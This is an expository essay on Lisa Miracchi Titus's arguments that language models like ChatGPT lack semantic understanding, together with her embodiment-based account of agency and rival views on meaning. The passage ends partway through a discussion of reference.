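# Lisa Miracchi Titus on what AI systems lack, and the debate over whether language models understand

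## What does Titus argue about ChatGPT and semantic understanding?

Lisa Miracchi Titus is a philosopher of mind who studies what makes people, animals and perhaps machines intelligent. She published her earlier work as Lisa Miracchi. She earned her doctorate at Rutgers in 2014, held a fellowship at New York University and then took a post at the University of Pennsylvania, where she was affiliated with the robotics laboratory, according to *Lisa Miracchi*, a CU Boulder profile from her visiting post there. She later taught at the University of Denver, and in 2024 she joined Meta, which builds language models. There she leads policy work on AI for young people, AI agents and the social and economic effects of AI, according to a biography from ConnectSafely, an online-safety nonprofit.

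In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), Titus argues that nobody yet has good reason to think it does. The paper went online in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Semantic understanding here means a grasp of what words and thoughts mean that shapes what a system does. Titus assumes that humans and many animals have it and that laptops, toasters and trees do not.

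### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. In their survey of the philosophical debates, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the resulting model a completion engine. It continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation.

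Post-training turns the language model into a chatbot. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training OpenAI describes as similar to ChatGPT's. About forty contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. The target in this last step is human approval of a whole answer rather than a match with the next word.

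Titus uses her own term, "statistics-of-occurrence models", for the systems she criticises. A model belongs to this class if its designers built it to represent where words occur in text, or trained it to predict text from such data. The class includes models of any size, from older and much simpler programs such as Word2Vec to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It also includes image generators, which learn from pictures paired with captions.

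### The argument

In numbered form the argument runs roughly like this.

1. A system understands meaning only if the meanings of its states causally explain what goes on inside it and what it does. Titus calls this the Functioning Criterion.
2. Behaviour that looks meaningful ("meaning-semblant" behaviour, in her phrase) does not show that a system meets the criterion, because very different inner workings can produce the same behaviour.
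3. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so facts about where words occur correlate strongly with facts about what they mean. A model that responded only to the first kind of fact would still produce meaning-semblant behaviour.
4. Everyone in the dispute agrees that these models pick up word statistics. If that is enough to explain the behaviour, an explanation that adds sensitivity to meaning is more complicated and gains nothing.
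5. So the default should be the Statistical Hypothesis, on which the models track word statistics that correlate with meaning and do not track meaning itself. Its rival, the Semantic Hypothesis, needs evidence that word statistics cannot explain.

The first premise states only a necessary condition for understanding and leaves open what else it might require. Titus takes no position in the paper on whether understanding needs consciousness or some bodily engagement with the world, although she defends views about bodies elsewhere. A strict reading of the criterion could disqualify every computer, because circuits respond to voltages and never to meanings as such. For the sake of argument, Titus sets aside the more demanding view she prefers and counts a system as meeting the criterion if the best causal explanation of how it works mentions what its states mean, even though their formal properties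 produce the effects. The test is whether we explain the system better by saying that it tracks meaning or by saying that it tracks something else.

Premise 2 raises a worry, since behaviour is also most of the evidence we have that other people understand. Titus answers that we have much more evidence than that, because we see other people act in an immense range of situations, we know from our own case what goes on behind such behaviour, and their brains resemble ours. Animals share some of this through common evolutionary history. With a chatbot, the evidence is text in a window, and people are easily fooled by text. ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966, seemed to many of its users to understand them, though hardly anyone today thinks it did.

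### Carrying information and using it

Titus's argument depends largely on a distinction between carrying information and functioning to represent it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the number of rings correlates with the number of years, but nothing in the tree counts the rings. In Titus's usage, a language model carries information about meaning whenever its internal features correlate well enough with facts about meaning. She grants that these models do, but this leaves open whether they work by means of that information.

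Millière and Buckner similarly distinguish between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses, and they show how to test for each. Suppose researchers suspect that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They first train a small program to read "singular" or "plural" off the model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the information is present. They then erase that information and leave the rest alone. If the model starts to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects, it was using the erased information. Titus objects that enthusiasts have usually shown only that the information is present.

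Her main illustration comes from word vectors. Word2Vec learns to predict which words appear near which others, and in doing so assigns each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. One can then pose an analogy, such as "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what?", as arithmetic on the vectors.

vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − x

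To answer the question, one solves for x and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction, hoping to find "Cambodian". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tried nearly twenty thousand such questions. They classed some as syntactic, including this nationality example and walking/walked, and others as semantic, such as brother/sister or a capital and its country. One version of the program, CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, got 24% of the semantic questions and 64% of the syntactic ones right. Skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word, got 55% and 59%. Only the exact word counted, out of a vocabulary of 82,000, so guessing would have scored close to zero.

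Titus explains the result without appealing to nationality. "Switzerland" and "Swiss" differ in the words that typically surround them in much the same way as "Cambodia" and "Cambodian" do, and the arithmetic relies on that similarity. She also mentions the criticism that "Cambodian" may just be the nearest word to "Cambodia", in which case the Swiss half of the sum contributes little. This is more likely because Mikolov and colleagues excluded the words in the question from the search.

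Later mathematical work supports Titus on this example. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the analogy pattern from the probabilities with which words occur together, and reports that the pattern survives even when all the word pairs in a given relation, such as king and queen, are removed from the corpus. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does something comparable for categories. Words that are close together on a tree of kinds (a poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal) occur together more often than distant ones, and the theory shows how that alone can shape the vectors. A defender of understanding could object that the 2025 derivation starts by treating each word as a set of yes-or-no semantic attributes that determine which words occur together, so meaning is still indirectly part of the explanation.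 Titus can reply that meaning explains why the corpus has its pattern, while the pattern explains why the network has its vectors. That seems right for Word2Vec, and she could have put more weight on the fact that the researcher does the subtraction, while the program never uses the difference between "Switzerland" and "Swiss" for anything.

### Linda the bank teller

Her other main example is about reasoning, and she chose it because it looks like better evidence. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

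Bhatia (2017), in *Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics*, tested three sets of word vectors on the problem. Bhatia averaged the vectors of all the words in the description, did the same for each possible answer, and checked which answer's average pointed most nearly in the same direction as the description's. In all three sets, "feminist bank teller" was closer to the description than "bank teller". Titus reports that the vectors' answers resembled people's in other ways too: they failed to account for base rates, were correct well above chance on real-world questions, and tended to be right where people on average were right. Shared mistakes are more telling than shared successes, because there are fewer ways to reach the same wrong answer than to reach a correct one.

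Titus again finds that word statistics suffice. Descriptions like Linda's appear near "feminist" far more often than near "bank teller", so including "feminist" in the average moves the answer closer to the description. Nothing in the model needs to represent what being a feminist is. This is persuasive, but Bhatia would hardly object to it. Bhatia thinks people make the error because they too learn which things go together and answer by strength of association, and uses the vectors to quantify that theory. The disagreement is about human judgement. If Bhatia is right, some of it relies on associations much like those in the vectors, so showing that a machine's answer relies on them does not distinguish the machine from a person who gives the same answer.

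### Could word statistics simply be meaning?

Titus takes seriously a reply based on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists have long used and which holds that words with similar distributions in text have similar meanings. She accepts this as a correlation. Some people interpret it more strongly, as the claim that being sensitive to how words are distributed is the same as being sensitive to what they mean. If that were right, the models would easily pass her test.

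Titus objects that this would make our own understanding largely an illusion. To judge that Linda is a typical feminist is to attribute a property to a person, which requires some sensitivity to what would make somebody a feminist. Similarly, a person who notices that tables and chairs go together has noticed something about furniture, while a model trained on text is at best sensitive to something about the words "table" and "chair". If sensitivity to words were all there is to understanding, then what seems to us like understanding furniture would really be only sensitivity to words. Philosophers call such a view an error theory, and Titus thinks we should avoid one about our own minds if we can.

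The objection works against somebody who says that humans have nothing more than word statistics. It works less well against somebody who says that word statistics are one sufficient way of tracking meaning and that people also have another, through seeing and handling things, because that person need not deny anything about humans. Titus's remaining answer is that this claim is weaker than the exciting one, that machines understand as people do, even though both use the word "understand". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point to her paper for the debate over meaning and suspect that much of it will depend on how far one accepts distribution in text as a theory of meaning. They are probably right about this part of the argument.

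### What post-training changed

ChatGPT is not a pure text predictor, and Titus asks whether post-training could have made it sensitive to meaning. If raters reward truthful answers, perhaps the model needs that sensitivity to earn the reward. The relevant evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Its appendix reports gains for InstructGPT over GPT-3, and Titus cites a doubling. She dismisses this evidence because, she writes, nearly all of the increase came from uninformative replies such as "I have no comment" where the model would otherwise have been wrong. This suggests that post-training taught the model to withhold some wrong answers but changed little else.

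This misreads the source. Ouyang and colleagues report a doubling in answers that were both truthful and informative, so evasions cannot account for it. "I have no comment" comes from a separate test, in which the prompt tells the model to say exactly that unless it is certain.

| Prompt | Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
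| Ordinary questions | InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Questions plus the "no comment" instruction | GPT-3 | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Questions plus the "no comment" instruction | InstructGPT | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Uninformative answers account for more than half of the gain in truthfulness under the special instruction, but none of it under the ordinary prompt.

Titus makes a smaller mistake in the same passage when she says that the trainers put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues asked for that order in their final evaluations, but in training they put helpfulness first when the goals conflicted. This correction helps her argument a little, because the reward was less closely tied to truth than she supposed.

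This removes the evidence for the brake, but Titus's main argument survives, because higher scores are still only behaviour, and by premise 2 behaviour does not settle how a system works inside. She does lose a positive reason to think that post-training leaves a model's inner workings much as they were. Millière and Buckner mention an opposing argument, that training on human preferences can give internal states the function of carrying information about the world, because the states that last are those that contribute to factually accurate answers. OpenAI's admission that this training contained "no source of truth" gives Titus a partial answer, because a reward model learns what raters approve of, and raters can approve of a plausible falsehood.

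### Pictures do not help much

Titus argues that learning from images gives a model little advantage over learning from words, because pictures share only a few properties with the things they depict. A photograph of a dollar bill may contain right-angled corners, as the bill does. But being a cat, or riding a skateboard, is not a property of any arrangement of pixels. Even with dollar bills, most photographs show the bill at an angle, so the image contains no right angles, and a picture in the style of Salvador Dalí may show no corners at all. A model will therefore learn whatever complicated combination of image features goes with the caption "dollar bill", and it will respond to those features in the same way whether or not the bill has them.

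She also cites behavioural evidence. Critics asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car that is above a toaster, and none of its ten attempts was correct. This evidence is odd to find in the paper, because if success at such a task would not show understanding, then failure by one system from 2022 is a weak reason to deny understanding to the whole class of systems. That reason weakens further as image generators improve.

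### From training objective to inner workings

The word-vector examples are easier cases for Titus because a person does the arithmetic and the program does little except store the vectors. GPT-3 and ChatGPT do their own computing through many layers, and her argument about them relies more on how they are trained. She reasons that because they are still trained to predict text, the most straightforward reading is that the added computation encodes finer statistics of the same sort.

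Millière and Buckner warn against a pattern of reasoning close to this one. The "redescription fallacy" is to infer that because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else and so cannot have more sophisticated abilities. People who reason this way overlook post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Grzankowski and colleagues, whom they cite for the point, give the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy when its makers refined it for children who were already playing with it. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company never reworked it for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. A chatbot resembles Play-Doh because its developers have trained it further for other purposes.

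Neither paper accuses Titus of the fallacy, and in its strict form she does not commit it. Her conclusion is about where the burden of proof lies, and she says outright that she has not shown that models definitively lack what understanding requires. She thinks the most interesting reply to her is that a model might become good at prediction by becoming sensitive to meaning. She wants evidence for this from inside the network. She names causal abstraction analysis as a suitable method, but finds the one relevant study, of a model called BERT, insufficient.

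Still, Titus relies too heavily on the training objective in placing that burden. Simplicity favours the Statistical Hypothesis only if word statistics explain the behaviour, and for large models she only sketches how they might. She suggests that a model could summarise an article by picking up how often a term appears, phrases like "I will argue that", and the first sentences of paragraphs. That is possible, but "statistics of occurrence" can be read very broadly. The probability of the next word in a detective story depends on who the murderer is, so a network that identified the murderer in order to predict the word would be sensitive to a statistic and, on the face of it, to the story as well. If the hypothesis covers that network too, it is hard to see what could count against it. If it does not, it makes claims about what happens inside these models, and those need testing as much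 as the other side's claims do. For example, if GPT-3 summarises by relying on such signposts, its summaries should become much worse when the signposts are removed.

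## Why does Titus tie intelligent agency to a body and an environment?

Titus's argument about ChatGPT leaves open whether a computer could understand, so long as the meanings of its states helped explain what it does. In earlier work she takes a stricter view, arguing that computation alone never amounts to intelligent use of information and that anyone building an intelligent agent has to organise computation, body and environment together. That argument begins with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI.

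### The frame problem

The puzzle arose in the 1960s, when AI researchers wanted programs to deduce the results of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose a program has both rules and the information that an object is red and in the house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving things changes their colour.

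A programmer can add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so M actions and N properties call for nearly M × N axioms. A small world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000. A single default rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise, would be far simpler. Classical logic cannot express this rule because its exceptions are open-ended (moving an object into a pot of paint, for example, does change its colour). Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, which have more or less solved the narrow problem.

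Philosophers took up a broader version of this problem. Suppose a robot that makes tea stores its information about the world as a long list of sentences. When it takes a cup from the cupboard, it must update the position of the cup, and of a spoon if one was resting in the cup, but not the room temperature or the date. Checking every sentence after every movement would take far too long, so the robot should check only the relevant ones, but which ones are relevant depends on the task. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and the shelf under the cup is now bare, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for recognising each context, but those rules would have to pick out the relevant features of the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this would require further rules, and so on in an infinite regress.

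### From meanings to the world

In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Titus, writing as Miracchi (2020), treats the broad problem as a design question: how can a machine use information to be competent at the kinds of task that intelligent agents perform reliably? She thinks the problem has lasted because researchers assumed that mental processes simply are computations. On that assumption, which philosophers call computationalism, researchers have to find symbols whose formal relations mirror the relations of meaning among thoughts.

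Titus first argues that intelligent agents respond to meanings. For example, someone might realize that an ex-spouse is manipulating their children in order to control them. This inference depends on what the ex-spouse did and why they might have done it, and it usually involves strong feelings. Titus thinks nobody has accurately described such reasoning in non-mental terms, and she suspects that consciousness plays a part in it.

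Titus next argues that meanings relate an agent to the world. A belief about Toni Morrison is about a particular woman, so describing it as that belief means describing more than what is happening in the believer's head. One can specify a computation, however, completely by its formal properties, which are physical features of the machine or abstractions from them, such as strings of 1s and 0s. The world enters only as input that is already in the right format. This independence makes computers so useful, because a program runs the same way wherever the machine is. But it also means that a program can at best have formal relations that happen to match relations of meaning, and Titus concludes that the match will hold only where someone keeps the body and the environment under tight control.

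Her example is the rule that you should bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation can be spoken, emailed or posted, in any wording, and the gift can be wine, flowers, dessert or a toy for the colleague's child. But if the colleague is also a close friend, the same words may be a request for advice on how to invite someone else, and you may have bought the wine for yourself. Nor is there a narrower rule linking particular kinds of invitation to particular gifts, since an emailed invitation need not make flowers any more likely than a spoken one does. The only reliable regularity is the general one between invitations and gifts. Titus infers that no algorithm that maps particular sights and sounds to particular movements could capture it. She thinks much of acting intelligently consists of triggering the right algorithm in the right situation, and that computationalists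 overlook this.

Titus compares intelligence to the control of body temperature. An animal keeps warm or cool by several mechanisms, such as shivering and sweating, and when one fails, another usually compensates. Losing one mechanism therefore seldom matters much, but losing the whole capacity can be fatal. The capacity has its own causes and effects, and natural selection can act on it. It depends entirely on the mechanisms, the body and the surroundings, but it is not identical to any of the mechanisms, because the way they work together explains it. Titus suggests that computation may contribute to thinking as shivering contributes to a steady temperature.

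The comparison supports only part of her conclusion. Shivering is not temperature control, but a set of such mechanisms, each responding to local conditions, keeps an animal's temperature steady in very different surroundings. Computation might likewise produce flexible behaviour without being identical to thought. The claim that it can do so only in restricted conditions needs separate empirical support. The dinner rule example now provides some evidence against that claim. A current chatbot recognises an invitation in almost any wording and can usually distinguish it by context from a request for advice in the same words, although its inputs and outputs are strings of tokens. Titus could answer that people have already done part of the job by turning the invitation into text, and that the chatbot does not have to arrive at the dinner with wine.

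Brains also raise a difficulty, because a neuron responds only to the signals that reach it, so one could describe a brain, like a program, without mentioning the world. Titus can accept this because she takes the agent to be the whole animal in its surroundings, not the brain. But a running program is also part of a larger system, which may include cameras, files and people, so the question becomes how that larger system is organised. The argument makes the role of the environment clearer than that of the body.

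### How to build an agent

Titus is optimistic about artificial agents and expects computation to play a large part in them, but she rejects the assumption that researchers will find some computation that just is intelligence. *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) proposes a three-part method for investigating "artificial minded intelligence", meaning machines that have minds in the same sense that humans and animals do. The agent model describes the intelligent behaviour to be explained, in mental terms where necessary. The basis model describes the machine in computational, mechanical or behavioural terms, and in the 2020 version it also covers the environment. The generative model connects the two by showing how changes in the basis make a difference to the agent. Titus calls this generative explanation. It resembles causal explanation, except that a cause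 makes a difference to what comes later, whereas here lower-level features make a difference to a higher-level capacity that exists in virtue of them.

*Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research* (Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi, 2020), which Titus wrote with two roboticists, gives the simple case of two ways to hold a steam engine at a set speed. In one, an electronic sensor measures the speed and a motor opens or closes the steam valve. In the other, spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and adjust the steam mechanically. The behaviour to be explained is the same in both, but the basis models differ. The generative model is the mathematics that shows why the engine settles at the set speed.

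The study applies this scheme to six projects with legged robots, all from one research group. It replaces the term "agent model" with "emergent model", which is more general and does not imply a mind. Each robot exploits what the psychologist James Gibson called an affordance, a feature of the environment that offers an opportunity for action.

| What the robot does | What it senses | What it takes advantage of |
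|---|---|---|
| Runs on sand with less wasted energy | Speed of the sinking foot, distance to the ground | Sand absorbs less energy from a slower foot |
| Stands on uneven ground on six legs | Current drawn by its motors | Some poses take less effort on that ground |
| Holds a steady heading across evenly spaced bumps | Position and speed of its rotating legs | Repeated collisions turn its body to a stable angle |
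| Climbs a wooded hill | Local slope, nearby obstacles | The slope points towards higher ground |
| Reaches a chosen goal among complicated obstacles | Its own position, obstacles it recognises from a catalogue | Safe paths appear once it treats each obstacle as a simple round one |
| Rearranges several objects | Its own position, distances to nearby surfaces | Safe paths around obstacles, while a planner sets the order of the tasks |

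The robot can save energy on sand without a model of the ground, although the researchers who programmed it clearly had one. When a leg pushes off, the foot, which is much lighter than the body, can shoot deep into the sand before the body begins to rise. The energy lost depends on the square of the foot's speed, so a fast foot wastes a lot of the motors' work. The researchers programmed the leg to act like a spring with a damper, and made the damping increase in proportion to the speed at which the foot sinks. This slows the foot, which reduces the loss. They tested the controller in simulation and on a physical imitation of yielding ground.

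Roberts and colleagues accept internal representations. The fifth robot recognises obstacles from a catalogue learned in advance, and the sixth adds a symbolic planner. They recommend saving complicated representations for tasks that need them. That is sensible engineering, but it takes the programme only a short way towards its goal. The mathematics works because somebody can define success in physical terms, such as energy used or height gained. Nobody can yet define "did not arrive empty-handed" that way, as Titus's own example was meant to show.

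Even so, she gives robotics a central place in AI research. She sees only one workable route to a machine that responds to meaning: start with simple robots and gradually bring their behaviour closer to intelligent behaviour. This judgement about research strategy could be wrong even if her account of intelligence is right.

### How the 2020 view relates to the 2024 paper

Titus does not rely on any of this in the paper on ChatGPT, where she stays neutral about bodies and sets aside the more demanding view she prefers. She does connect the two projects in a note, where she says that understanding at root has to do with reasoning and agency. She does not spell out the more demanding view there, but her 2020 paper (Miracchi 2020) contains a likely candidate: an intelligent agent is causally sensitive to meanings as such, whereas a computational system is sensitive only to the formal features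 that represent them.

Researchers could find out whether a language model meets the 2024 standard by examining its network, but nothing they found there could show that it meets the 2020 standard, which no computation meets on its own. So a defender of language models could answer the 2024 argument and still have to answer the 2020 one, while rejecting the 2020 view altogether gives no reason to reject the 2024 paper. The 2024 argument is also less vulnerable to evidence about behaviour. Titus writes that it does not depend on what the models can do, only on there being another explanation for it. The 2020 paper offers an explanation of why AI systems fail, so their successes bear on it directly.

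### Agency without a body

Some philosophers require less for agency. Patrick Butlin, as Millière and Buckner summarise his view, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn, can produce this ability, and Millière and Buckner think that many agents built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin thinks that a system has desires only if it also uses its goals in reasoning and acquires a coherent set of them through learning, but most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers.

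Butlin's condition mentions neither meaning nor bodies, so a system could meet it without using information intelligently in Titus's sense. The hill-climbing robot also seems not to be an agent for Butlin, because it responds to the slope by a fixed rule and learns nothing. Yet Titus wants to begin with just this sort of machine.

In *Transforming Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) set a much stricter standard for agency. They work in a tradition that models agency on living things, which maintain themselves by their own activity, so that things can go well or badly for them. They argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is not the lasting source of its interaction with its environment. They conclude that it lacks autonomous agency, although it can carry out tasks that people have given a purpose.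 They agree with Titus about chatbots, but for a different reason. Their standard would also exclude the robots she discusses, since none of them maintains itself, but her 2020 argument does not require an agent to do so.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) distrust arguments in which a critic names a feature of minds and says that AI lacks it. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they discuss eight things it supposedly lacks, including a body. They sometimes reply that the feature is unnecessary. If some animals communicate without it, for example, then communication doesn't require it. At other times they reply that the system has the feature in an unfamiliar form. For instance, they explore the idea that a language model perceives the world through a long causal chain, which runs from things to people's perceptions of them, then to what people write,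 and then to the model's training.

Cappelen and Dever also reverse such arguments. Suppose Smith has signed a confession to shooting Jones, and someone objects that the killer must own a gun and Smith does not. If the only evidence that Smith has no gun is that most people in the area have none, it is sensible to conclude that he owns one. Similarly, if ChatGPT obviously answers questions, and answering questions requires understanding, then it understands. Cappelen and Dever admit that this works only when the starting point is more secure than the objection. Their starting point is what one can observe ChatGPT doing, and Titus denies that such observations settle much, so the reversal will not persuade her.

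The reply that a body is unnecessary is a stronger objection. Titus argues that meaning requires relations to the world, and having a body is one way to have them. She could respond that the long causal chain only delivers inputs, and that the world plays no part in how the computation then proceeds. This is a fair description of a chatbot that answers from its training. It is less accurate for a software agent that runs a program, reads the error message, changes the program and runs it again, because the environment shapes each step.

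### Are AI systems still brittle?

In 2020 Titus described AI systems as brittle, inflexible and highly specialised, and blamed the attempt to use formal relations in place of relations of meaning. She cited robots' difficulties at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, and neural networks that did not transfer well to new problems.

AI systems are no longer "highly specialised". General-purpose software agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and the same models write essays and prove theorems. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a network became less specialised as researchers trained it to work out the values of variables in computer programs, where one variable may take its value from another. The network began with shallow rules of thumb tied to particular contents, and later developed a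 general method that works for any variables and values. Titus could reply that these are still restricted conditions, because such programs have formally defined inputs and outputs. But within those conditions, the network became less brittle through further training alone, without a body.

Language models can still be brittle. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of a trick question, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Most of the studies they cite for such failures date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about how common the failures are in the newest models.

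Robots are a closer test of her proposal because they have bodies. *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks* (2025) describes a robot that makes a hot drink, which is almost the same task as that of the philosophers' imaginary tea-maker. A language model turns a spoken request into code, drawing on a store of example solutions, while cameras and force sensors let the robot adjust as it works. The robot coped with drawers it had not seen before and with varying amounts of ingredients, and it could pour accurately when its view was blocked. The force sensors support Titus's emphasis on the body. The robot fits her research strategy less well, because its ability to interpret the request came from a model trained on text rather than from simpler bodily skills built up gradually. This is also a single demonstration, and people had written known constraints into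 the example solutions.

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record, and the company's published safety analyses find that they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But driving also involves rules like the one about dinner. "Do not drive where the authorities have stopped traffic" depends on what people mean by cones, signs and parked patrol cars, and a stoppage can take any number of physical forms. A car could be safer than people on average and still misread a situation that most drivers would understand at once.

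An error of that kind would not prove that no agent is present. Cappelen and Dever call this inference the performance–existence fallacy. They point out that small children give absurd answers and adults misremember things, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Likewise, a low crash rate does not show that a car understands what a road closure means.

The successes therefore refute the prediction, or at least its claim that computation can manage only highly specialised tasks. They do not refute Titus's account of genuine agency, but they weaken the case for it. She presented the failures of AI as what one should expect if computationalism is false, and wrote that "this is exactly what we do find". If those failures supported her account, successes must count against it. She could reply that a software agent or a driverless car is already a computation organised with an environment. Her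 view would then explain the success but no longer give much reason to deny agency to systems without bodies. Or she could say that imitation has gone further than anyone expected. She would then need to say what a genuine agent could do that a very good imitation could not, because her method depends on measuring such differences.

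## Do a language model's words have meaning, and would that amount to understanding?

Titus thinks that meanings relate an agent to the world. A model trained only on text has had no contact with dogs, so one might conclude that its word "dog" means nothing. One might also suppose that if the word does mean something, the model understands it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

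People easily confuse three questions: whether the words a model produces refer to things, whether its internal states have content (are about anything), and whether the system understands. Ordinary machines show that the answers can differ. When a station display reads "The train to Leeds is late", the word "Leeds" refers to a city, although the display only lights up the letters it receives. A route planner has an internal state that stands for Leeds and guides its search, but few people would say that it understands what a city is. Titus's paper on ChatGPT is about understanding, but also about content, because her Functioning Criterion requires the meanings of a system's states to help explain what the system does.

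### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) respond to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus can say the right things about coconuts, but it could not pick one out from a group of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach meaning.

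Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent. San Francisco has no king, but one can reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Concrete words raise the same difficulty. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considers all these cases when learning the term, so the things it applies to cannot fix its meaning. In each case, roughly, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from such relations to other concepts. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

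A model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also cite a mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single measurement followed over time. Text is a similarly limited record of how people use concepts, but it may preserve more of their structure than one would guess. For example, one model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, although it had never seen colours.

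They think that models trained on text need not lack meaning and probably have some important aspects of it, though they don't think models capture human concepts perfectly. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so in their view the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts. They suggest that the most human-like understanding may require agency and perception similar to ours.

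Titus disagrees with Piantadosi and Hill about content. She writes that a representation meaning "dog" must plausibly bear some relation to dogs, and relations among concepts do not supply one. Still, a model with the right conceptual roles might meet her Functioning Criterion. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model's internal states have such roles and also cause what it writes. If so, the best explanation of its answer to a question about stamps could well mention how stamps relate to payment. Titus would want evidence that the states follow relations of meaning and not just regularities in which words occur together. Piantadosi and Hill mostly offer evidence that models perform well, or that the geometry of their vectors resembles that of human judgements. Neither shows that a model uses information about meaning. But Piantadosi and Hill also point out that if meaning consists in relations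 among internal states, one cannot tell from a model's training objective whether it has any. This counts against Titus, because her case for the Statistical Hypothesis relies heavily on that objective.

Another worry is that the same pattern of relations can describe many things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example of the word "and". Conceptual role theorists say that "and" gets its meaning from two rules: we may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and we may infer either part from "A and B". But an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, and it need not be about truth or inference. This is a strong objection to so small a pattern, but far fewer things would fit a network that connects stamps to payment, letters and thousands of other concepts. Still, even a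 rich network can fit more than one thing, as an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows.

### Words with a history

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves like H₂O. Before either planet had chemistry, people on both would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences, but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Semantic externalists conclude that a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as which liquid people were dealing with as they came to use the word.

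In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article making this claim. Gödel, not Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

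Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, explain it by the history of the name. Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. Deference to experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", because ordinary speakers rely on people who know trees to identify them.

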